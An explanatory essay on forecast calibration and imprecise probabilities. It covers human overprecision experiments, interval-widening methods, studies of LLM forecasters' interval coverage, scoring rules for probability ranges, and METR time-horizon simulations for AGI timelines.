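The topics are in the same order in both columns, but the numbers in the first column vary only about half as much. Participants gave narrower distributions on topics where they could justify them, but still claimed too much knowledge on every topic. With only five topics, this is suggestive at best. Participants may also have been responding to how much temperatures or commutes vary, which they judged fairly well on average, rather than to their own ignorance.

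A further experiment made the change in knowledge obvious. For three questions, the researchers either told 672 participants the most common range or withheld it. For the next three, they either did the same or switched. Even people who were no longer told the range didn't spread their probability more widely in response. In the first round, participants' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 8 percentage points with the information and 11.5 points without it.

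The next experiment tested whether people understand that ignorance should affect their probabilities at all. One group of participants picked the range they thought most common and estimated the chance that a random person fell in it. Another group estimated what share of people fell in the most common range, whichever it was. The first group should have given lower answers, because they might have picked the wrong range, but their answers averaged 41%, almost the same as the second group's 42%. The true share was 41%, so the second group was nearly right, but only 28% of people fell in the ranges the first group had picked.

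Asking participants how confident they were didn't change these averages. But in the group that had picked a range, each step up a five-point confidence scale was associated with a probability about 10 percentage points higher. Unsure participants lowered their probabilities, while sure participants raised theirs above what even certainty about the range would have justified, so the two effects cancelled out. A forecaster who asks herself how sure she is may therefore widen some forecasts and narrow others without becoming less overprecise overall.

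### Does widening improve the score?

Being wrong makes people widen their ranges, though usually not enough. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed chief financial officers who repeatedly forecast share returns. After a return fell outside an executive's range, the executive's next range was wider, but the group's ranges remained much too narrow. Boutros and colleagues propose that the executives learned sensibly but started out much too confident.

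For example, a forecaster might believe that her errors have a standard deviation of 6 points and then make an error of 20. If she gives her belief the weight of 50 past errors, her new variance is (50 × 36 + 400)/51, so her standard deviation rises only to 6.6 and her forecast widens by 9%. If she gives it the weight of 5 past errors, her standard deviation rises to 9.8 and her forecast widens by 64%.

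This suggests that the most overconfident people may learn the least from their misses. The Association for Psychological Science reports that in experiments by Mannes and Moore, more confident participants adjusted their estimates less after feedback on their accuracy.

Telling people to widen their ranges has had similar results. Soll and colleagues recount that Alpert and Raiffa pleaded with their students, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" After feedback, the students' next answers were better calibrated but still too narrow. In Moore and Swift's political tournament, forecasters who had training and worked in teams were less overconfident than the average participant. But that result doesn't separate the effect of training from that of teamwork, and it concerns the probabilities of events rather than the widths of ranges.

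A formula can widen a forecast without anyone having to feel unsure. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, explain how the US Federal Reserve does it:

1. Collect the forecasts that several private and government forecasters made over the past 20 years.
2. For each quantity, such as inflation, and each forecasting horizon, calculate the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error).
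3. Add this error to the policymakers' median projection, and subtract it, to get a range that should contain about 70% of outcomes.

If the typical error for growth two years ahead is 2 percentage points, the 70% range extends 2 points on each side of the forecast. An 80% range would extend about 2.6 points if the errors are normally distributed. The Fed uses a separate error for each horizon, so its ranges are wider for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones, a difference the economists got wrong.

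The method's ranges depend on which past errors it includes. Reifschneider and Tulip report that estimated uncertainty for economic activity grew considerably after the 2008 financial crisis. Ranges built just before the crisis were therefore based on an unusually calm record. A forecaster who doubted that record might have set better ranges than the method did, but she would have had to decide how much to widen them without data on the size of the next surprise.

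A forecaster who already publishes ranges can use her own record to correct them. For each past question, she divides the distance from her central estimate to the answer by the distance from that estimate to the end of her 80% interval on the same side. A ratio above 1 means the answer fell outside the interval. If her ten ratios are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1 and 3.5, only half of her intervals contained the answer.

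If the next question resembles the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven. The chance that it is no larger than the ninth, 2.1, is 9/11, or 82%, so she should extend both sides of her next interval to 2.1 times their original length. This is a simple version of conformal prediction. It works whatever the distribution of her errors, but only if her next question is like her past ones, so ten forecasts of next year's benchmark scores would not justify multiplying the width of a 30-year timeline by 2.1.

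There is good evidence that formulas can improve scores when the record is long and the questions are alike. Gneiting and Raftery improved sea-level pressure forecasts this way, but they had thousands of forecasts of the same quantity to work with, and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

### When extra width makes a forecast worse

Widening forecasts can make them worse if the extra width goes to the wrong questions. Suppose a forecaster answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Her typical error is 2 years on the easy ones and 8 years on the hard ones, but she states widths of 2 and 4 years. The table compares three ways of raising her average stated width from 3 years to 5, assuming normally distributed errors. The last column shows the average extra log loss compared with ideal widths.

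| Strategy | Width on easy questions | Width on hard questions | Coverage of 80% intervals | Extra loss in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the widths alone | 2 | 4 | 64% | 0.40 |
| Widen only the hard questions | 2 | 8 | 80% | 0 |
| Widen everything by the same factor | 3.3 | 6.7 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Widen only the easy questions | 6 | 4 | 74% | 0.73 |

If she widens only her forecasts on the easy questions, her coverage rises from 64% to 74%, but her score gets worse. Someone who checked only her coverage would wrongly conclude that the extra width had helped. Widening every forecast by the same factor gets most of the benefit, even though it makes her easy forecasts too wide. So a forecaster who knows she is overprecise, but can't tell on which questions, may still do well to widen all her forecasts.

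Widening a forecast is also a poor substitute for moving a misplaced centre. Suppose a forecaster is always 8 years too early, and outcomes vary around the right centre with a standard deviation of 6 years. If she states a width of 6 years, widening to the best available value, 10 years, improves her expected score by 0.38 nats. Moving the centre 8 years later and keeping the original width improves it by 0.89 nats. Widening is better only if she has no idea in which direction she is wrong, and a forecaster whose benchmark forecasts keep coming in too low has some idea of the direction.

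### Tests on AI forecasters

Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers can ask them the same questions many times under different conditions. The results in this part are about AI forecasters, and human forecasters may behave differently.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news, such as the size of a coming shortfall in the silver supply. The models could search a collection of older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5%. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have needed to be about 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

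All the models gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, which Qin and Andriushchenko take as a sign that the models have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. But this pattern may partly come from dividing both the width and the error by the true answer. Suppose a model gives an interval of 80 to 120 on two questions, and the answers are 50 and 200. The relative errors are 1.0 and 0.5, and the relative widths are 0.8 and 0.2. The relative width is larger where the relative error is larger, even though the model gave the same interval both times.

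The models seem to have the same weakness as the people in the experiments. A model could keep searching until it was ready to answer, and it presumably searched more when a question was hard. The intervals contained the answer about 86% of the time after one round of searching but only 65% after five. So even when a model's extra searching suggested that a question was hard, the model didn't widen its interval enough to compensate.

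Asking for 90% intervals helped. GPT-5.4's intervals contained the answer 68.2% of the time when the researchers didn't specify a confidence level, and 75.3% when they asked for 90%. Its average loss under a version of the interval score fell from 11.44 to 7.32. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by a similar amount. This comparison overstates the benefit of the instruction, because the researchers graded both sets of answers as 90% intervals even though the first prompt hadn't asked for them. Some models also had problems that wider intervals alone wouldn't solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but contained only 68% of the answers.

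*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which wider intervals did not clearly improve forecasts. DeepSeek models predicted how planned changes would affect the performance of small machine-learning systems, using either a description of the experiment alone or the description plus a structured explanation of why the change should work. In one set of 144 cases, the explanations made the 80% intervals 21% wider on average, but coverage went from 51.4% to 49.3% and the interval score showed no clear change. More than half of the explanations had reached the forecaster as empty forms, so the intervals grew even though there was often nothing new to read.

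In another set of 120 cases, the average width of the intervals for accuracy doubled from 4.63 to 9.37 percentage points. If errors were normal and every interval had doubled around the same centre, coverage would have risen from 59% to about 91%. Coverage actually rose only to 61%, and the interval score got clearly worse. Perhaps a few very wide intervals raised the average, or most of the added width went to cases that the forecaster would have got right anyway. Ning and colleagues weren't trying to make the models doubt themselves, so this tests added width rather than self-doubt.

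Some evidence suggests that AI systems can also doubt themselves too much. In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, Schwarz (2026) describes an audit of 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent estimated 1.34 million from the primary and past elections, called the method unstable, and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted.

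The agent's answer of 25% means that it lowered the centre of its forecast, without giving a reason, instead of only widening the range. If its best guess was 1.34 million, with errors equally likely in both directions, widening the range should have moved the probability of exceeding 1.3 million toward 50%, but never below it. Human forecasters can make the same mistake if they respond to doubt about a short timeline by moving the whole distribution later. The audit covered only the agent's worst forecasts, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and Schwarz calls the examples rare.

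Better data may come from ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems with human superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. It planned to add questions that ask for quantiles in autumn 2026, which would make it possible to compare the widths of forecasts as well as probabilities.

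### What about AI timelines?

No study appears to have tested whether forecasters who doubt their accuracy forecast AI timelines better. A full test would need each forecaster's distribution, a measure of their self-doubt, and the arrival date, which isn't known yet.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) comes closest to linking confidence with the width of timelines. The researchers surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked for the probabilities of four near-term events, such as the arrival of fully self-driving cars by the end of 2021. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. The researchers treated this as a sign of poor calibration, reasoning that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future.

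They then checked whether these 41 experts had different timelines from the rest, after adjusting for job, region, gender and conference. They measured width as the logarithm of the number of years between the 10% and 90% quantiles. For AI that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, the two groups' medians did not clearly differ, but one group's timelines were about 1.8 times as wide as the other's if a single system had to do all the tasks, and about 1.7 times as wide if many specialised systems could share them. For three less demanding levels of AI, the differences in width were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

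The paper doesn't state which group had the wider timelines, and the published table would look the same if the researchers had labelled the groups the other way round and the result were the opposite. The obvious guess is that experts who avoided certainty on the near-term questions also gave wider timelines. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the analysis "ultimately inconclusive" and suggest a more careful experiment.

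Even a clear result would have shown only that some people are consistently more certain than others. The survey couldn't score anyone's timeline, and an answer of 0% isn't always a sign of bad judgment. For example, an expert who gave a 0% chance of fully self-driving cars by the end of 2021 got the best possible score on that question.

The same survey also shows that a difference in dates can look like a difference in confidence. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier timelines for a single system able to do 99% of tasks, and the paper describes them as less uncertain. Their medians were about 46% as far away as other people's, and their distributions were about 47% as wide in years, so they were almost exactly as uncertain as everyone else relative to the time they expected to wait.

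## When should a forecaster give a range of probabilities?

The forecasts described so far give a single probability of arrival by each date, however wide they are. Ord's 80% interval covers almost a century, but he still gives a definite 50% chance of arrival by 2038. A forecast of "a 40% chance by 2035" is precise even if the forecaster spreads the other 60% over the next hundred years. "Between 20% and 60% by 2035" is imprecise because the forecaster doesn't choose a number within the range.

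We can draw an ordinary timeline as one curve that shows the probability of arrival by each date, and an imprecise timeline as a band between two such curves, as in this invented example.

| AGI arrives by the end of | Lower probability | Upper probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 5% | 30% |
| 2035 | 20% | 60% |
| 2045 | 35% | 80% |
| 2060 | 50% | 90% |

This forecaster's median could fall anywhere from about 2033, when the upper curve passes 50%, to 2060, when the lower one reaches it.

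A forecast is imprecise only if the forecaster has no basis for weighting the probabilities she is considering. If she thinks 20% and 60% are equally likely to be right, she should average them and say 40%. The AI Futures range of "35% to 65% before 2028" isn't an imprecise probability, because each author gave one number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise forecaster to a committee whose members each hold a precise distribution. Her lower probability is the lowest that any member gives, and her upper probability is the highest. These ranges can leave out information that the members' distributions contain. Suppose the members' probabilities of arrival range from 20% to 60% by 2035 and from 30% to 70% by 2040, and every member puts exactly 10% on the years in between. Someone who saw just the two ranges could conclude only that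 the chance of arrival in those years is between 0% and 50%.

### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote an influential 1991 book on imprecise probability, defined lower and upper probabilities through bets. A forecaster might be offered a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. Her lower probability is the highest price she would pay for the ticket, and her upper probability is the lowest price she would sell it for, both as shares of the $100.

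If a ticket pays $100 when an event happens, a forecaster who gives the event a range of 20% to 60% would buy the ticket for up to $20 and sell it for $60 or more. She would do neither at a price in between, such as $40. A forecaster with a precise probability of 40% would buy at any price below $40 and sell at any price above it.

Her range for the opposite outcome follows from the same prices. If she sells the ticket for $60, she gains $60 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035 and loses $40 if it does. She would get the same result by paying $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035, so her lower probability for "not by 2035" is 40%.

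Many people treat unfamiliar bets in a way that a single probability can't explain. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than blue, but the second implies the reverse, because yellow wins either of those bets.

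If the probability of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, both choices make sense for someone who compares worst cases. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red, compared with 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow", compared with 1/3 for "red or yellow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another possible explanation, which is that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet can rig the odds. It also notes that some experiments find the pattern less common than most researchers assume.

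### How to ask for a range

Most surveys ask for one number, so they can't distinguish a precise 40% from a vague one. *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2019) tested a way to distinguish them in the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. The same method can be applied to AI timelines.

1. Ask for the chance as a number. Suppose the forecaster says there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2035.
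2. Ask whether she meant exactly 40% or was rounding or approximating. If she meant it exactly, stop there.
3. If she was rounding, ask her to try again without rounding, and tell her that she may give a range if she is uncertain about the chances. She might say "38%", or "between 20% and 60%".

Under the same procedure, if someone volunteers a range, the interviewer asks what single number they would choose. If someone says "don't know", the interviewer asks whether they are uncertain about the chances and, if so, invites them to give a range.

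The economists asked people without dementia to estimate their chance of ever developing it, and analysed 1,255 sets of answers. The table leaves out the few people whose answers they couldn't classify.

| First answer | Meant it exactly | Was rounding a single number | Gave a range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 34.8% | 14.3% | 46.5% |
| 0% | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% |

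Nearly half of the respondents gave a range, but only 6.5% did so without prompting. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and about one in ten was at least 80 points wide. An ordinary survey would have recorded most of these people as holding a precise probability.

Giustinelli and colleagues found little support for some researchers' suspicion that people say "50%" when they have no idea. People who said 50% had a range in mind about as often as people who gave other answers did on average, and their ranges were no wider than usual. About a quarter of the people who said 50% meant exactly 50%.

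The ranges seem to reflect missing information. The survey also asked some respondents for the chance that they would buy long-term care insurance, and 42% gave a range. That share fell to 25% when the interviewer told them to suppose they would never develop dementia, and to 17% when they were to suppose they would. More educated people were also more likely to give ranges, which counts against the idea that ranges simply come from confusion about percentages.

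Another reason to doubt the widths is that people may have copied them from the prompt. Its three examples, "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", describe ranges 10 or 20 points wide. Of the people who gave a number and then a range, 61% gave a range of exactly 10 or 20 points. About 31% also gave a range that didn't contain their own first number, so either the first answer was careless or the follow-up changed their minds.

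The method also can't show why someone gave a range. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished between people who have a definite probability but can't state it exactly and people who have no definite probability at all. Both might say "between 20% and 60%". More careful questioning could eventually find a single number, but only for the first group.

Even when a survey asks for single numbers, rounding can make the answers imprecise. In 2010, Manski and Molinari used the pattern of each person's answers to many questions in the same survey to infer how coarsely that person rounded. They then treated each answer as a range. If someone uses only multiples of 10, for example, an answer of 40% could mean anything from 35% to 45%. If someone says only 0%, 50% or 100%, an answer of 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%.

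*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari) found that about half of respondents rounded their answers less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale. Only about 5% did the opposite. If AI forecasters round in the same way, "40% by 2035" has probably been rounded more than "3% by 2028".

### Why ranges are hard to score

Ordinary scoring rules apply to a single probability for each outcome, and simple ways of extending them to ranges fail. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table compares two ways of extending the Brier score to the range from 20% to 60%.

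| Forecast and method | Loss if AGI arrives by 2035 | Loss if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20–60%, averaging the scores of both ends | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 40%, scored normally | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20–60%, scoring only the end nearer the outcome | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0–100%, scoring only the end nearer the outcome | 0 | 0 |

If we score a range by averaging the scores of its two ends, a single forecast of 40% scores better than the range whatever happens, so a forecaster who cares about her score would never give a range. If we count only the score of the better end, every forecaster should say "0% to 100%".

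A cleverer rule might seem able to balance these temptations, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no real-valued scoring rule for ranges is strictly proper. The result relies on conditions that most people would want a score to meet:

- The score is a single real number that depends only on the forecast and on whether the event happened.
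- A small change to either end of the range changes the score only slightly.
- No honest forecast does worse than some other forecast whatever happens.
- Each forecaster expects her honest range to score strictly better than anything else she could report.

These conditions conflict. A forecaster could start at 20–60% and change one end at a time, moving to 30–60%, then 30–70%, then 20–70%, and back to 20–60%. The score each range would get if AGI arrives by 2035 changes smoothly along the way and ends where it began. Two different ranges on this loop must therefore get the same score, just as a hiker who walks a loop must pass through some altitude twice.

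Those two ranges score the same if AGI arrives. If one scores better when AGI doesn't arrive, a forecaster who honestly holds the other range should report the better-scoring one instead. If they score the same in that case too, she has no reason to prefer reporting her honest range. This problem doesn't arise for single probabilities, because they lie on a line from 0% to 100% and can't form a loop.

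In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue against the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of how close they are to the truth, and that rational beliefs can be imprecise. He can't keep both views if closeness to the truth is measured by a score that meets the conditions above.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* also offers a strictly proper *lexicographic* score, which is an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. We compare two forecasts by the first number on their lists and look at the next one only to break a tie. This avoids the conflict, but we can't average such scores across questions in the usual way or say how many points a forecaster loses for giving a bad range.

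When an imprecise forecaster has to choose between two reports, some of the probabilities in her range may favour one and some the other, and she then can't choose without pretending to know more than she does. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that the person who will use the forecast therefore has to tell her their preferences. For example, a ministry might tell its adviser that it will plan for the worst case in her range, so that she knows how it will use each end.

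Calibration is also harder to check with ranges. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines a set of predictions as calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. A forecaster who gives 40% to each of 20 events is calibrated if exactly eight happen. Höltgen also mentions a weaker criterion for imprecise predictions. A natural version would require the number of events that happen to fall between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who gave 20–60% to each of the 20 events would then pass if anywhere from four to twelve happened.

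By this standard, a forecaster who always says "0% to 100%" is certain to be calibrated. He has predicted only that between none and all of the 20 events will happen, which is always true. He would also pay nothing for any ticket and sell none for less than its full payout, so his forecast gives no guidance about which bets to take. As with intervals of dates, coverage is useful only if narrow ranges are also rewarded, and the theorem limits how well any single score can reward them.

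### Does thin evidence call for a range?

Ranges are hard to score, but the usual reason for giving one is that some evidence doesn't justify a single number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A forecaster asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste has no statistics to consult and no obvious symmetry to rely on, so 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary.

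Joyce argued in 2005 that when evidence is incomplete, we should avoid precise probabilities altogether and represent our opinion by all the probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Walley similarly thought that a lack of information was the most important reason for imprecision. On this view, even a forecaster with unlimited computing power should not give a precise answer about the bag, because the evidence doesn't support one.

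AGI will arrive at most once, and forecasters disagree about which past events resemble it, so their evidence may be more like what they have about the bag than what they have about a coin they have tossed thousands of times. John Maynard Keynes thought we have no basis for calculating a probability for some matters, including the obsolescence of a new invention.

Elga thinks this view is mistaken because it can't explain how a rational person should act. Suppose a bookmaker offers a customer two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. The customer knows both are coming, learns nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money.

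- **Bet A:** she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens. The table shows the expected gains for a few probabilities of rain.

| Probability of rain | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

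Anyone with a precise probability will accept at least one bet, because A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%. Suppose instead that the customer's probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Each bet is favourable at some probabilities in her range and unfavourable at others. If she may refuse any such bet, she may refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5 from accepting both.

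The forecaster who gives 20–60% for AGI by 2035 would avoid this trap at these stakes, since Bet A breaks even at 60% and so is never unfavourable within her range. She would fall into it at different stakes. Suppose Bet A loses $10 if AGI arrives by 2035 and wins $10 otherwise, while Bet B wins $14 if it arrives by then and loses $6 otherwise. Together they guarantee a $4 gain, but she would reject both because each has a negative expected gain in part of her range. As her probability rises from 20% to 60%, A's expected gain falls from $6 to −$2 and B's rises from −$2 to $6.

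Elga considers several rules that would stop her from refusing both bets, and rejects them all:

- **Use the midpoint.** A person with a range of 10–80% would bet as if the probability were 45%, and would value a $100 ticket at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it seems too thin to support a price of exactly $45.
- **Narrow the range after each choice.** Refusing Bet A would shrink the range to 60–80%, so she would then accept B. But she would be changing her mind about the weather without learning anything about it. If someone put on a raincoat, this rule could make him more confident of rain.
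- **Make a plan and keep to it.** On refusing A, she would plan to accept B. But B pays the same whether or not she was ever offered A, and she cares only about money, so Elga sees no reason for the earlier offer to matter.
- **Judge the whole sequence.** Refusing A and refusing B could each be rational while refusing both is not. Elga objects to this for the same reason, since it makes the rationality of refusing B depend on a bet that no longer affects her money.

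Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities, but he doesn't claim that the evidence always singles out one number. Two rational forecasters could give 20% and 60% on the same evidence.

Some defenders of imprecision accept that refusing both bets can be rational. Levi accepted this even before Elga's paper, because he thought it too rigid to demand that every choice fit a single probability distribution. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that an imprecise forecaster can choose reasonably. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, contends that Elga's argument fails if imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness, like that of words such as "tall".

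Elga himself later accepted a more specific objection. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he agreed that his argument doesn't work against a rule of maximising the minimum expected gain. Someone who follows this rule judges each option by the least favourable probability in her range. We can work backward through the bets for the person with a range of 10–80%:

1. If she has already accepted A, then accepting B guarantees her $5. Refusing B leaves her with A alone, which has a minimum expected gain of −$5. She would accept B.
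2. If she has refused A, then B alone has a minimum expected gain of −$7.50, while refusing it gives $0. She would refuse B.
3. When she decides about A, she can foresee both of these choices. Accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so she accepts A.

She takes both bets and collects the $5. Sahlin and Weirich defend the same rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. So people with imprecise probabilities don't have to turn down guaranteed gains. But Elga points out that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which is strange for a forecaster to want.

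### When learning something widens the range

Someone might pay to avoid information because of an effect called dilation, in which learning something makes a range of probabilities wider. Suppose an AI company has run a secret test on its new system, and a forecaster gives a 20–60% chance that the system passed. She also tosses a fair coin and doesn't look at it, so her probability of heads is exactly 50%. Then a reliable informant who knows both results tells her, "The coin landed heads if the system passed, and tails if it failed."

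To update, each member of her imaginary committee applies the ordinary rule for conditional probability. If a member gives probability q to the system having passed, then

P(heads | message) = 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

So her probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 20–60%. If the informant had instead said that the coin landed tails if the system passed and heads if it failed, her probability of heads would have been 1 − q, a range of 40–80%. She knows before the informant speaks that either message will leave her with a range 40 points wide.

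She is now offered a bet that wins $11 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. Before the message, its expected gain is $0.50. If she maximises her minimum expected gain, she would refuse the bet after either message, because its expected gain is then negative at the least favourable probability in her range. If she has to hear the message before deciding, she would therefore pay up to $0.50 not to hear it. A forecaster with a precise probability who maximises expected gain would never pay to avoid information that costs nothing to use.

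Defenders of imprecision can say that the widening is reasonable. The forecaster still knows that the coin is fair, but she has learned that how it landed depends on a test result she knows little about. Her range for heads doesn't show this link, though the committee's distributions do. This explanation makes dilation less mysterious, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid information.

A range can also fail to narrow when it should. Suppose a forecaster wants to assume nothing about how often AI companies meet their announced deadlines, so she starts with a range of 0–100%. Each member of her committee estimates the rate by adding some imaginary past cases to the real ones. If the companies meet ten deadlines out of ten, a member who started with 990 imaginary failures will still give only 10/1000, or 1%. If there is no limit on how many imaginary failures a member can start with,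 some members will still be near 0% however many deadlines the companies meet, and the forecaster's range will never narrow.

She can fix this by limiting how many imaginary cases each member starts with. If each has exactly two, the range after ten successes runs from 10/12 to 12/12, or 83% to 100%. After a hundred successes, it would be about 2 points wide. The range then shrinks as evidence accumulates, as supporters of imprecise probability want. But she had to choose the number two, and the evidence justifies that number no better than it would justify a single starting probability.

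### What a planner can do with a range

A range is most useful when both ends lead to the same decision. Suppose a ministry is considering a programme that would prevent $100 million of losses if AGI arrives by 2035 and would do nothing otherwise. If a forecaster puts the probability of AGI by then at 20% to 60%, the programme's expected benefit is between $20 million and $60 million. The ministry should fund the programme if it costs $10 million and reject it if it costs $70 million, and in either case it can decide without a single probability.

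If the programme costs $30 million, it is worth paying for only if the probability is above 30%, so the ministry can't decide from the range alone and needs a further rule. If it uses the midpoint, it will pay up to $40 million. If it wants to minimise its largest expected loss, it will pay up to $60 million, which is its expected loss without the programme at the upper end of the range. A forecast of 40% would have hidden this choice between rules, but the range doesn't help the ministry make it.

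With wide enough ranges, this could happen to almost every important decision. Some people even argue that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. Someone who linked to Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 thinks this argument relies on imprecise probabilities. They agree with Elga that probabilities should be precise, so the argument doesn't concern them.

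A planner who is also deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs more than a range. Suppose the forecaster says, "My probability is 40%, but a study due next year is equally likely to move it to 20% or 60%." If the programme costs $30 million, paying for it now has an expected net benefit of $10 million. If the ministry waits, it will pay only if the probability rises to 60%, when the net benefit is $30 million, so waiting is worth $15 million on average. The study is therefore worth up to $5 million if the delay does no harm. The ministry couldn't calculate this from "20% to 60%" alone, because the range doesn't include the chance of ending up at each end.

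This more detailed forecast is also easier to check, since we can see next year how far her probability moved and score the 40% as usual after 2035. If a forecaster can defend her weights on 20% and 60%, she should give them. If she can't, a range is better than made-up weights, but she should also give the single number she would use if she had to choose, so that we can score it. The ministry will then know that she doesn't much trust that number, and that it has to decide for itself how cautious to be.

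## How do models of AI progress arrive at a width?

Some forecasters build a model instead of choosing the width of their forecast directly. They pick a measure of AI progress, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what level would count as the milestone. They still have to judge how uncertain they are about each input, but they can check some of those judgments against data.

### Drawing the inputs at random

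Most of these models use simulation:

1. Give each uncertain input a distribution instead of a single value.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Compute the arrival date that follows from those values.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The date by which a tenth of the runs have reached the milestone is the 10% quantile, and the other quantiles work the same way.

A good example is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It works like the 80% horizon in LEAP's survey, but with a success rate of 50%. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that relates that time to an AI's chance of success, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

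Suppose the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. According to a May 2026 note on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, so we can start from 16 hours. The milestone is 125 times longer, which is about seven doublings (log₂ 125).

How long this takes depends on which years we use to estimate the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three estimates.

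| Trend since | Doubling time | Years from 16 to 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 131 days (confidence interval 107–161) | 2.5 (2.0–3.1) |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 |

Counting from May 2026, the milestone would arrive around the start of 2028 on the fastest trend and in early 2030 on the slowest. Later data have barely changed the longer trends. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results for 26 AI models, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days for models since 2023.

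The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, that adds 2.7 doublings of uncertainty, or 8 months at the fast rate and 17 months at the slow one. This range is realistic, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider.

The simulation treats 89 and 196 days as an 80% interval for the doubling time, and 8.5 and 55 hours as a 95% interval for the starting horizon. A draw of 110 days and 30 hours gives arrival in 1.8 years, while a draw of 180 days and 10 hours gives 3.8 years. If both inputs are normal on a log scale, the 80% interval for arrival runs from about 1.6 to 3.6 years away. Fixing the starting horizon at the middle of its range barely changes the interval, to 1.6 to 3.5 years. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the larger one, here the error in the doubling time, accounts for nearly all the width.

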